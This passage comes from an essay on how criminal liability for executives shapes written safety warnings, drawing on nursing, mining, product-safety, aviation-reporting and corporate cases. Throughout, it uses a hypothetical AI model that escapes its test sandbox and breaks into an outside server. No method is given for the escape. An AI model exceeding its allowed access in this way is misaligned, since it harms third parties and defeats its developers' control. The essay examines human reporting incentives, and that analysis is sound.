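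Suppose a law fined an AI developer $10 million each time the authorities discovered that one of its agents had broken into an outside server. Without monitoring, there are ten break-ins a year and the authorities discover one in ten, so the developer expects to pay $10 million a year. With monitoring, engineers catch problems early and there are only six break-ins, but the authorities use the logs and alerts to discover half of them, so the expected fines rise to $30 million. The developer therefore expects to pay less in fines if it leaves monitoring off. But if monitoring cut the break-ins from ten to one, the expected fines would fall to $5 million, so the perverse incentive depends on how many break-ins monitoring prevents and how many it exposes.

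Arlen's argument also suggests a remedy, which she developed with Reinier Kraakman in 1997. The law can reduce the penalty for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. With an 80 per cent reduction, the developer in the first example would expect to pay $6 million, and monitoring would be worthwhile if it cost less than $4 million a year. US prosecutors now offer companies leniency of this kind.

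Leniency for self-reporting works less well for people than for companies. An executive decides how much to spend on monitoring but gets no discount of her own when the company reports itself, and the company may earn its discount partly by naming her. She also can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, as a company in effect passes on a fine. A leniency policy can therefore give the company a reason to look for wrongdoing and still leave her with a reason not to. If only the company can be punished, she may still lose her job over bad news, but she has much less reason to fear a memo that records it.

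In *Governing Corporate Compliance* (2009), Miriam Baer argued that prosecutors' influence makes compliance (a company's efforts to stay within the law) adversarial, which undermines the cooperation between companies and government that it is meant to produce. In *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017), Todd Haugh argued that companies have copied the methods of criminal law by policing and punishing their own staff, and that employees who see the resulting rules as illegitimate find it easier to excuse breaking them. If Haugh is right, a researcher whose incident form opens with a warning about prison might treat the form as a trap and fill in as little as possible. Both articles are arguments about incentives and psychology, and neither measures how many warnings companies miss as a result.

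### Reporting after the Vaught verdict

According to Fortune (2022), many nurses said in interviews that their colleagues would be much less likely to report their own errors or even near misses. Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one academic hospital between May and July 2022, soon after the verdict. All eight thought that publicity about such cases might affect how promptly people report errors. Some described facing discipline, or the threat of it, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. But eight volunteers, recruited partly through one another, can show how the fear works but not how common it is, and they were mostly predicting other people's behaviour.

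The available counts of error reports do not show a lasting fall. *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, found that error reports had risen over the year at two hospital systems, Hackensack Meridian Health and Cleveland Clinic. Hackensack had made its reporting software easier to use and had begun rewarding staff for reporting problems before they caused serious harm, and the pandemic had eased. Leaders at both systems were happy to discuss their safety record with a journalist, so their hospitals may not be typical.

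Pennsylvania has much broader figures, because it requires hospitals to report events that harm or could harm patients. Reports there fell in 2022, the year of the verdict, but rose to 287,997 in 2023, close to the 2021 total, according to *Patient Safety Trends in 2023* (Kepner and Jones, 2024). Reports of serious events, the kind most likely to interest a prosecutor, rose by 20.6 per cent in 2023. The total rose by another 9.5 per cent in 2024, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania's patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) puts the 2025 total at 326,672.

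If the verdict caused the dip, the effect wore off within about a year. The verdict may have had no effect, since hospitals were also recovering from the pandemic and Vaught's trial took place in another state. Kepner and Jones warn that yearly changes may reflect variation in reporting rather than anything broader. The figures also cannot show how many reports Pennsylvania would have received without the verdict, but they are evidence against the prediction that one conviction would silence nurses across the country for years.

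### Fear of the boss and fear of prison

Nearly all of this evidence concerns front-line staff, and most of it concerns fear of a superior. AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don't report medication errors, near misses* describes a review of 42 studies, which found that the main influence on nurses' decisions to report was how they expected superiors, colleagues and patients to react. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey in Jeddah, between 50 and 60 per cent of nurses said they would rather not report an error than face various consequences, including their manager's reaction, trouble with the courts and looking incompetent in front of co-workers, and the last two were cited by roughly equal numbers.

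*Clinical incident reporting behaviors and associated factors among health professionals*, which surveyed 291 staff at an Ethiopian hospital, comes closer to isolating the effect of legal fear. The odds of reporting incidents were about 68 per cent lower among staff who feared a legal penalty than among those who did not. But they were also about 69 per cent lower among staff who complained that they got no feedback on their reports. Both estimates are imprecise, and a survey taken at one moment can't establish causation. If the estimates are roughly right, though, an AI developer that ignores its researchers' memos may lose as many warnings as one whose researchers fear prosecution.

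Fear of the law can also make people write more down. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier research, found that fear of litigation led some nurses to report more errors and document more carefully to protect themselves, but that hospitals with a culture of blame had poor reporting. After the Vaught verdict, some nurses who spoke to Dekeseredy and colleagues began insisting on written rather than spoken orders from doctors, even when this delayed care. An AI researcher would be doing much the same if she asked her manager to put "run the test anyway" in an e-mail.

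Vaught, a nurse, risked prison for her own act, but a researcher who reports a flaw in someone else's sandbox may risk nothing under a law that applies only to executives. If the researcher stayed silent, the cause would have to be loyalty, signals from the executive, or the lawyers, and the research on those causes covers workplaces where the boss was not facing jail. The argument is better supported where the person with the news is also the person at risk, which includes an executive reporting to her own board.

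Even then, silence is attractive only if it is legally safer than speaking. In Japan, where the authorities often treat fatal medical errors as crimes, *Doctor as criminal* (Starkey and Maeda, 2010) found that doctors' reports of patient deaths to the police rose by an average of about 19 a year between 1998 and 2008. Reports from families and others showed no significant increase. Japanese law requires doctors to report unnatural deaths to the police within 24 hours, and during those years the courts convicted the director of a Tokyo hospital for failing to report one. Doctors therefore had reason to fear prosecution for keeping quiet as well as for the fatal error itself.

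## The case that a documented warning gives dissenting staff leverage

People who favour jailing executives expect a written warning to put an executive in much the same position as those Japanese doctors. Once she has received it, doing nothing puts her at personal risk, which gives the person who wrote it something to bargain with.

### How a memo changes the bargaining

On Monday morning, the researcher whose model got out of its sandbox has almost no power. She cannot stop the test, and if she only tells her manager about the escape in person, he can do nothing and later remember the conversation differently. Suppose she instead e-mails the executive in charge of testing. She writes that the model reached another company's server at 2.14 on Sunday morning through an open connection, that every test machine has the same open connection, that closing it would take two days, and that testing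 should stop until it is closed.

Once the e-mail arrives, the executive can no longer deny that she knew of the risk. Before, she could let the test run without deciding anything, but letting it run is now a decision that can be dated. If the model breaks into a hospital's network on Thursday, a prosecutor can read the e-mail to a jury as proof that she knew. Deleting the e-mail could be a separate crime. She can see all this on Monday, when nobody has been hurt and the repair would take only two days. The researcher doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the executive can work out her own legal position or ask a lawyer, who will probably tell her to stop the test.

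The executive could reply that the risk is acceptable, but she would need reasons she was willing to defend in court, and other engineers could check them. If the researcher had only raised the concern in the corridor, he or she would not have got even a written refusal.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that carrying on has a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious harm. If harm occurs, prosecutors have a 1 in 100 chance of convicting an executive who received no warning and a 1 in 4 chance of convicting one who did. The warning raises her overall risk of conviction from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200. Few executives would run that risk to save two days, but quite a few might run it to save a product on which the company's next round of funding depends. A warning should therefore give staff the most leverage when the executive would give up little by acting on it and believes that prosecutors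 would charge her.

The same reasoning could apply to a middle manager who would rather shorten the finding to "containment anomaly, patched". If prosecutors could also charge him for withholding a warning, he could avoid much of that risk by forwarding it intact, and so could the next person to receive it. People would then pass bad news up the company out of fear. A law aimed only at senior executives gives him no such reason to forward the warning.

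### What to write down, and what to keep

A warning works as notice only if someone can later prove that a particular person received it and could understand it. "I'm worried about our containment culture" is a poor warning because the executive can say she had no idea it meant an open connection on the test machines. A memo addressed to "leadership" lets each recipient assume another will deal with it. The date shows how long the executive had to act. A proposed remedy makes it harder for her to claim, as John Park of Acme Markets might have, that she was powerless to prevent the harm. A cheap remedy is also easier for her to accept.

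Repeating the warning strengthens it, because missing one e-mail might be an oversight, but missing four is hard to explain that way. In *US v. Donald Blankenship*, an appeal court opinion on a coal executive's conviction, Wynn (2017) held that a jury may infer wilfulness when violations continue despite repeated warnings.

The researcher also needs her own record in case the company's copy disappears, but she has no general right to take company documents home. AI developers commonly require staff to sign confidentiality agreements, and a memo about how a model escaped may contain trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't cover keeping test logs on a personal laptop in case they are needed later.

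When employees have copied documents to support a legal claim, courts have weighed how the employees obtained the documents, whom they showed them to and whether they could have preserved the evidence another way. In 2015 New Jersey's Supreme Court let prosecutors pursue theft and misconduct charges against Ivonne Saavedra, a school board clerk who had taken hundreds of confidential documents for her lawsuit against the board. A researcher takes less risk if she notes the date, subject and recipients of her memo and asks a lawyer before she keeps anything more.

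### California's 15-day deadline

Under most criminal laws, a warning matters only after something has gone wrong. California's Corporate Criminal Liability Act of 1990 (Penal Code section 387) comes closest to attaching a deadline to the warning itself. A manager with "actual knowledge" of a "serious concealed danger" must inform Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, and warn affected employees, both in writing. According to the text published by FindLaw, the manager has 15 days, but must act immediately if there is an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. Normally no report is due if the company removes the danger in time.

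Where the act applies, an employee who sends her manager convincing evidence of a danger leaves him with at most three lawful options: fix it, report it, or show that someone else already has. If he knowingly does none of these, he commits a crime even if nobody is hurt. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a $25,000 fine for an individual, and a $1 million fine for a company.

The act defines a manager as someone with management authority who has actual authority over the safety of a product or business practice, or over research or testing connected with it. That could include the head of a testing team as well as a chief executive, but probably not a researcher who manages nobody.

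The definition of actual knowledge is broader than the phrase suggests. A manager has it if he holds information that would convince a reasonable person in his circumstances that the danger exists. An executive who read convincing logs but persuaded herself there was no danger would still "know" under this definition, so the excuse that worried Justice Kennedy in the deep fryer case would fail. But the definition would not cover an executive who never received the information.

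The act also contains a form of reporter immunity. Prosecutors cannot use a notification made under the act against any manager in a criminal case, except to prove perjury or a false statement. A frightened manager therefore has a safe way to meet the reporting deadline.

The act covers intangible goods and services, so an AI model could count as a product, but the act covers only certain dangers. Normal or reasonably foreseeable use must create a substantial probability of death, great bodily harm or serious exposure to a hazardous substance, and the danger must not be obvious to the people at risk. A model that breaks into a company's server doesn't ordinarily meet that test. The danger must also fall under the authority of an agency on a fixed list, which includes the regulators of drugs, road vehicles, aircraft and nuclear power but none for AI. California's Office of Emergency Services,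 which receives incident reports under SB 53, isn't on the list. The act might reach a manager who hid a lethal fault in diagnostic or self-driving software, but it probably wouldn't reach one who hid that a general-purpose model escapes its sandbox.

The new law alarmed managers at first. Inman's *Struggling to Understand State's New Corporate Accountability Law* quoted a vice president of the California Chamber of Commerce who thought that any manager in the state would find the law difficult to ignore. It is unclear how often prosecutors have used it, since there seems to be no public tally, and the act is not known for sending any prominent executive to prison. Cal/OSHA has a policy of recording the notifications of danger it receives from managers, but those records would not show how many managers faced charges for keeping quiet. Staff gain little leverage from a threat that executives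 have never seen carried out.

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the Hide No Harm Act in 2014, after General Motors had failed for years to recall cars with a deadly ignition-switch defect, and he reintroduced it in later years. A corporate officer who knew of a serious danger would have had 24 hours to tell a federal agency, and could have faced up to five years in prison for knowingly failing to do so. The duty was much like California's, but with a shorter deadline and a longer sentence. None of the bills passed. Even if one had, an executive at an AI developer would have had trouble knowing which agency to tell, because no federal regulator has general authority over the safety of AI models.

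### Blankenship and the memo from Bill Ross

Bill Ross spent 32 years at the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration before joining Massey Energy, a coal company, in 2008, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting. In June 2009 he told a board member and one of Massey's lawyers, Stephanie Ojeda, what he had found while training its staff. Ojeda set out his concerns in a memo to Donald Blankenship, the chief executive, and other senior managers. It was about as good a warning as a company can get, because an expert had described the problems and said what should change, and the recipients were named. Marra's *Blankenship on Trial* lists a lack of training and the need for more miners underground among Ross's concerns. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* quotes his description of an attitude at many of the mines: "if you can get the footage,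 we can pay the fines".

Blankenship recognized that the memo could harm the company. Ojeda e-mailed it to him on 25 June. Four days later, in a phone call he recorded himself, Blankenship said that if a miner died it would be "a terrible document to be in discovery" (Claims Journal, 2015). Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Blankenship had asked for the interview with Ross, and Marra quotes another recording in which he said he had meant to keep the result privileged. But the privilege belonged to Massey, not to him, and the jury eventually heard about the memo.

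Massey's chief operating officer, Chris Adkins, responded to Ross's findings by telling Ross to write out recommendations, and Marra reports that Ross wrote in July of being "thrilled" about a new Massey. The *Blankenship Appeal Brief* (2016), filed by Blankenship's defence lawyers, has a section on the company's Hazard Elimination Program. But inspectors found 549 violations at one mine, Upper Big Branch, in 2009, and staff told Blankenship that a shortage of workers was a main reason for them. According to Wynn, Massey still cut the number of workers there early in 2010. Less than two months later, on 5 April, an explosion at the mine killed 29 miners.

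In December 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully break mine safety laws, and acquitted him of the other charges, which included lying to the SEC and securities fraud. The judge imposed the maximum sentence, a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017, the year he was released, and in 2021 refused to overturn it on new grounds. Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021) explains that prosecutors had improperly withheld documents from the defence, but the court saw no reasonable probability that disclosing them would have changed the verdict.

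The memo helped to convict Blankenship, but prosecutors did not depend on it to show what he knew, because he had also been receiving daily reports of safety citations and they had his written instructions to supervisors to concentrate on producing coal. The memo achieved much less as leverage beforehand. It may have led Adkins to ask for the recommendations, but it did not keep enough workers in the mine. On tape, Blankenship responded by worrying about who might read it. However, the case is a weak test of the threat of prison, because the offence was a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year, and Blankenship was talking about lawsuits on the tape.

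### Chu, Loh and the burning dehumidifiers

Charley Loh and Simon Chu, executives and part-owners of Gree USA, faced a heavier penalty and had thought about that risk. Gree USA imported dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent. US law requires importers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerously defective. In 2008 Congress increased the penalty for knowingly and wilfully failing to report, and directors, officers and agents can now receive up to five years in prison.

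The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024) gives the prosecution's account of several warnings. In July 2012 the two men saw a YouTube video of one of their dehumidifiers on fire. They discussed a recall, circulated the CPSC's recall handbook among company officers and talked about the civil and criminal liability they might face if they withheld what they knew. In September they confirmed the defects with the manufacturer and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. An independent test then found serious hazards, and their own lawyer told them that they had to report. They did not report until March 2013, and in April they told the CPSC that the machines were safe to use. Between January and April their companies sold another 285,596 of the machines.

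A jury convicted Chu and Loh in November 2023 of conspiring to defraud the United States and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors wanted ten years each, and the defence asked for probation. In June 2025 the judge sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. Arnold & Porter's *In Benchmark Product Safety Case, Corporate Executives Sentenced to Prison* (2025) notes that they were the first executives to receive prison terms for failing to report under this law. Cooley's *Compliance Lessons From 1st Ever Product Safety Sentences* (2025) reports that both appealed. The appeals appear to be undecided.

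Here the warnings changed very little before the harm was done. Loh and Chu did report, but half a year late and, on the prosecution's account, falsely. Their conduct is harder to reconcile with the leverage argument than Blankenship's, because they had discussed criminal liability and still carried on. But they were part-owners facing an expensive recall, and in 2012 no executive had ever been convicted for this kind of silence, so the chance of conviction must have looked tiny. The clearest warning came from a lawyer they were paying, and no dissenting employee had put the case to them in a memo, as far as the prosecution's account shows.

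An executive who receives a similar warning today can look up what happened to Loh and Chu. Whether that makes her more cautious is unknown. She may also notice that the defendant in a later prosecution, which ended in April 2026, was a company. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) reports that Royal Sovereign, an importer of air conditioners, told the CPSC it knew of two fires when it knew of at least 16. Royal Sovereign received an $8 million criminal fine.

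Both the Blankenship and Gree cases reached court because the warnings failed. If Ross's memo had persuaded Blankenship to add workers and improve ventilation, the mine might not have exploded, and hardly anyone outside Massey would have heard of the memo. Trials therefore cannot show how often a written warning makes an executive back down, though an executive may, as these cases show, fully understand how the document could be used against her and still take the risk.

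### Executives who would rather not receive the memo

If written warnings increase executives' criminal exposure, executives may try to avoid receiving them. Coal industry associations raised a similar objection in Blankenship's appeal, arguing that treating reckless disregard of safety rules as wilful would deter mine operators from overseeing safety in detail. The court answered that an operator who closes his eyes to the safety rules is already acting with reckless disregard, so doing this would not protect him.

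That answer is strong for coal mines because the law makes operators primarily responsible for safety and sets detailed standards that they should know. It is weaker for AI developers, since federal law has no comparable mandatory standards for keeping a model in its sandbox. Where a crime requires knowledge, prosecutors would have to rely on the general doctrine of wilful blindness and show that the executive took a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

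An executive who sees an e-mail headed "Model reached outside server again" and tells her assistant to delete it unread has probably taken a deliberate step to avoid knowing what it says. This gives determined staff an advantage. The executive can discourage memos, but she can't prevent one from arriving, and her attempt to avoid it may become evidence. A researcher can also send the memo to several people, each of whom then knows that the others could testify. Chris Blanchard, who ran Upper Big Branch for Massey, told the jury that prosecutors had threatened to charge him unless he testified before the grand jury. He testified there that Blankenship had said it was cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines than to obey them.

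The doctrine gives dissenting staff much less leverage if an executive has made it clear over several years that people who put problems in writing do not get promoted, because a researcher may then never send a written warning. The leverage argument works best at a company where at least one person is still willing to send one.

### Risks to the author

An executive who cannot safely ignore a memo may retaliate against the researcher who wrote it. The executive could take her off the project, give her a poor review or accuse her of breaking her confidentiality agreement by keeping a copy. Supporters of the leverage argument can reply that the memo also protects the researcher, because it proves that the company knew about her concern before it punished her. But she may lose her salary immediately and wait years to win her case. An anonymous memo would be safer and might still count as notice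 if the logs were attached, but its author couldn't answer the executive's questions or negotiate over the repair.

The memo is also proof of what its author knew. Under a law like section 387, a researcher who heads the testing team might be a manager herself, so her own 15 days could start when she reads the logs, before the executive has heard anything. Telling the executive would not be enough. She would have to notify Cal/OSHA and warn affected employees, unless someone removed the danger or she knew that the required warnings had already gone out. The immunity would cover her notification to the state but not her earlier memo, which prosecutors could still use against her. But the duty would also give her leverage in the meeting, because she could truthfully say that the law requires her to report the problem unless the company fixes it by the 20th.

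## The case that the effect depends on who carries the legal risk

In that meeting, the same statute gives the researcher leverage over the executive and a reason to fear for herself. People who take the third position would put the executive, who can stop the test, at risk of prison and protect the researcher who reports the danger. On this view, nurses had reason to grow wary after RaDonda Vaught's conviction because prosecutors had charged the person who made the mistake and described it. A law that threatened only the people running the hospital might have had a different effect.

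### Immunity for pilots who report their mistakes

For half a century, American aviation has had a form of reporter immunity, a rule that limits the use of a report against the person who made it. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to tell pilots at other airlines.

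The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and punishes them for breaking its rules, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised to waive discipline, but it received few reports. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this to pilots' and controllers' distrust of the agency, partly because they believed it had manipulated data from an earlier study of near misses. In 1976 the FAA therefore had NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, receive the reports instead, and their number rose about tenfold. Since the FAA had already promised leniency, much of the increase probably came from the change of recipient.

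A pilot who strays below her assigned altitude can report it to NASA. NASA stamps the strip of the form that carries her name, returns it to her as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It then removes anything from the report that could identify her or anyone else. The FAA does not ask for the original and may not use the report to punish her. The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source, such as a controller, and find that she broke a rule. But if she can show that she reported it in time, the FAA will normally not fine her or suspend her licence.

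The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) limits this waiver to inadvertent violations that do not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. She must report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it. If her report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with her name still attached.

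The scheme excludes crimes, so it waives fines and suspensions but offers no protection against prosecution. That makes it an imperfect template for a law that threatens people with prison. Under the same scheme for AI, a researcher who reported that her model had broken into another company's server might be describing a crime, and her name would go to prosecutors. California's section 387 gives more protection to a manager who fears prosecution, because it keeps a notification made under the act out of most criminal cases.

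For its first three years, NASA's scheme protected everyone involved in a reported incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish this "blanket immunity". He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. John Burton, who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, replied that the FAA had lost more than a quarter of the blocked cases by missing its own deadline for asking NASA whether a report existed. The two sides compromised, and since then the scheme has protected only the person who files the report.

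Anyone writing a similar rule for AI developers would have to make the same choice. If the researcher's report also protected the network engineer who misconfigured the sandbox, she could warn the company without putting a colleague at legal risk. But a report that protected everyone involved would also protect the executive who let the test run, and it would lose most of its force.

The scheme survived the narrower waiver, which some of its defenders had feared would kill it. It received about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA. Some of that growth came about because airlines can now forward copies of reports from their own internal systems. Removing protection altogether seems to be more damaging. Eisenbraun describes an FAA programme on near misses, begun in 1968, that stopped granting immunity after about a year. Reports fell so far that the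 agency abandoned the programme.

### Whether the reports made flying safer

One pilot wrote to NASA about a moonless night approach to Las Vegas. A controller had cleared him down to 3,500 feet, and he asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning it was 4,800. His was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. NASA also says reports contributed considerably to a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions during critical stages of flight, and that it has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts.

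NASA concedes that the number of accidents all this prevented is "unknowable". The scheme has covered the whole country since it began, so there is no comparable group of pilots without it. Bond claimed in 1979 that his regional directors unanimously said they had learned nothing significant from the reports. He was arguing for a cut in protection at the time, and the Las Vegas case suggests that he was at least partly wrong.

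Immunity gives staff a reason to speak but does not give the person in charge a new reason to act. The January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington's Reagan National airport, which killed 67 people, points to this limit. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there and did not act on concerns that local controllers had raised. A working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Supporters of the third position would use criminal exposure to give the person in charge a reason to act, though nobody can say whether it would have led anyone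 to move the helicopter route.

### What happened when reporters lost protection in Europe

In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to disclose the contents of reports it had received. By 1998 it was getting half as many reports as in 1996, according to slides from the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law so that the authorities could not disclose reports or use them to prosecute the people who filed them. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) states that reports of problems in flight then rose by more than 75 per cent. But the same law made it illegal not to report, so immunity alone can't explain the increase. Danish pilots, like the Japanese doctors who had to report suspicious deaths, risked breaking the law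 if they stayed silent, but only the pilots had a legal assurance about what would happen to their reports.

Dutch prosecutors provided a rough test of the opposite policy in 2000, when they charged three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The Dutch air traffic agency said that its controllers then filed half as many reports. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, had seen no such fall elsewhere, according to an editorial in Flight International that recounted the case.

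That drop is far sharper than any in Pennsylvania's hospital reports after the Vaught verdict. This may be because the Dutch controllers had watched the authorities prosecute their colleagues, while Pennsylvania's nurses had read about a trial in Tennessee. But in both Denmark and the Netherlands, the people who lost protection were the ones who wrote the reports, so neither episode tests a law that threatens executives but not their staff.

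### Just culture and the people who draw the line

Few people in aviation want immunity for everything. Organisations with a just culture, which punishes recklessness but not honest mistakes, commonly sort cases by asking whether the person intended what happened, knowingly broke a safety procedure, or had inadequate training.

If the researcher left an outbound connection open because the standard template left it open, she made an honest mistake. It is less clear whether she committed a wilful violation if she opened it herself to download software, against a written policy that her whole team ignores because following it takes a day.

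In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) argues that no checklist can settle such a case. People at work routinely and knowingly adapt written procedures because the procedures don't fit every situation, and calling an adaptation a "violation" already favors the rule. Legal definitions of negligence don't settle it either, since they refer to what a "reasonable" or "prudent" person would do, and someone must decide what that is. A 2003 European directive told governments not to prosecute people over incidents they had reported, except for gross negligence, but those governments' courts decide what counts as gross.

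Dekker compares several ways to keep prosecutors and courts from deciding alone which conduct to punish. In some countries, an investigating judge reviews the prosecutor's case before it can proceed. In others, the prosecutor works inside the aviation regulator and understands the job, but the regulator may want to blame a pilot for its own poor oversight. Professional boards also know the work, but they may sacrifice a member to keep outsiders from intervening. AI engineers have no licensing board or dedicated federal regulator, so the company's managers would usually be the first to judge a researcher who reports a problem, and her report might embarrass one of them.

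Staff who do not trust whoever makes that judgement can stop evidence from being recorded. After a fatal crash in New Zealand in 1995, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording for a case against the pilots. Dekker writes that other pilots soon began disabling their recorders, and the country eventually changed its law.

A rule that bars prosecutors from using a report against its author avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to decide whether her mistake was honest. But it would also protect a reckless engineer who reported herself. If legislators add an exception for recklessness, a researcher deciding whether to report must again guess how a prosecutor will later see her conduct.

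### An invented example with an engineer and an executive

An engineer and an executive at an AI developer both suspect that a test environment is unsafe. The numbers that follow are invented and measure how much each person minds an outcome.

Stopping for repairs would cost the executive 10 in delay. If he carries on, there is a 5 per cent chance of serious harm. He counts prison as a loss of 1,000. If harm occurs, he has a 2 per cent chance of conviction when nobody has sent him a memo and a 30 per cent chance when somebody has. His expected penalty for carrying on is therefore:

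- without a memo, 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 1
- with a memo, 0.05 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 15

He would lose more than 1 but less than 15 by delaying, so he carries on unless he gets a memo. The engineer can work this out. She values the repair at 8 and expects to lose 3 from retaliation, so she gains 5 by writing to him.

Now suppose she approved the same test environment a month ago and her memo would reveal it. If she counts the legal risk as 6, reporting leaves her worse off by 1, so she keeps quiet even though the memo would have worked. With full immunity, that risk is gone and she reports. Partial immunity is also enough if it lowers the risk by more than 1.

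| Situation | His expected penalty if he ignores a memo | His response to a memo | Her gain from reporting | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only he is at legal risk | 15 | Stops the test | 8 − 3 = 5 | Yes |
| Her own sign-off puts her at risk too | 15 | Stops the test | 8 − 3 − 6 = −1 | No |
| The same, but she has immunity | 15 | Stops the test | 8 − 3 = 5 | Yes |
| Conviction after a memo is only 10 per cent likely | 5 | Carries on | −3 | No |
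| He faces no criminal exposure | 0 | Carries on | −3 | No |

In the last two rows, she would suffer the retaliation without getting the repair. The memo works only if it raises the chance of conviction above 20 per cent, where the expected penalty equals the cost of delay, so immunity for the engineer can't make up for weak enforcement against the executive.

The executive also has a motive to keep the memo from reaching him. He expects to lose 1 without it and loses 10 through delay with it, so the memo leaves him 9 worse off. He could silence the engineer by making her expect to lose more than 8 from retaliation. A longer prison sentence would not strengthen his motive, because he can always avoid prison by accepting the delay.

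Weak enforcement may be worse for candid reporting than no enforcement. If the chance of conviction after a memo is only 10 per cent, a memo raises the expected penalty from 1 to 5 for the person who carries the legal risk. He would ignore the memo, but he would still rather not have it on file. If he faced no criminal exposure, he would have no legal reason to discourage anyone from writing one.

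He no longer has a motive to block the memo if his chance of conviction is 30 per cent whether or not he receives it, roughly as it might be under the doctrine used to convict John Park. He then stops the test either way. But prosecutors could jail him under such a rule without proving that he knew of the danger.

### What the example leaves out

Both people in the example are more self-interested than most real people. The executive cares about prison and delay but not about the people his model might harm, and the engineer feels no loyalty to him. If avoiding a part in sending him to prison were worth more than 5 to her, she would stay silent even with full immunity. Some engineers, though, would report at a personal loss because they thought it right.

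Her warning is also correct, and it is the only one he receives. Suppose instead that engineers send memos to protect themselves, and that only one in ten describes a real danger. If he can't tell which ones do, the average chance of harm per memo falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. His expected penalty for ignoring a memo falls from 15 to 1.5, so he ignores them all.

Aviation has some experience with defensive reporting. Bond complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. NASA now encourages much the same habit with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" It can handle the volume because it employs specialists to read the reports and pick out the urgent ones. If an AI developer's staff sent everything straight to the chief executive, she would get more warnings than she could read.

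### What would have to be true

Whom prosecutors charge would largely determine whether a real law worked like the first row of the table or the fourth. If they mostly charge engineers and middle managers, staff have good reason to fear that their own memos will be used against them, and senior executives have little reason to act on those memos. Executives would believe in the threat only if they saw convictions often enough.

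Engineers will report a problem only if they think fixing it is worth more than the harm they would suffer from retaliation, and compensation that arrives years later may not reduce that harm enough. Executives must also be unable to close the reporting channel, whether by routing reports through lawyers or by making it known that they prefer phone calls. Closing it would be harder if reports also went to a second recipient outside the executives' control, as pilots' reports go to NASA.

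The effect also depends on why people kept quiet before executives faced the threat of prison. Immunity could help if they feared prosecution, but it would not remove a fear of their managers, which executives' exposure might reduce or worsen. If several people each knew part of the problem and none recognised the danger, nobody was withholding a warning, so changing who might go to prison would do little to produce one.

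## What stopped the warnings at General Motors and Boeing

Employees of General Motors (GM) knew by 2005 that the engine in one of the company's cars could cut out on the road, but GM did not recall the car until 2014. At Boeing, a test pilot got an alarming result in a simulator six years before the first of two 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people. Investigators mostly found that something other than fear of prison kept these warnings from senior management, though GM's staff did write with lawsuits in mind. The two cases therefore give only limited support to the argument that criminal exposure suppresses bad news.

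### An ignition switch below specification

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related models, a bump from a knee or a heavy key ring could turn the key from "run" to "accessory". The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. The fullest account of how GM handled the fault comes from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM's board hired in March 2014. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained in its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. GM did pay for the report, and Valukas left it to others to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

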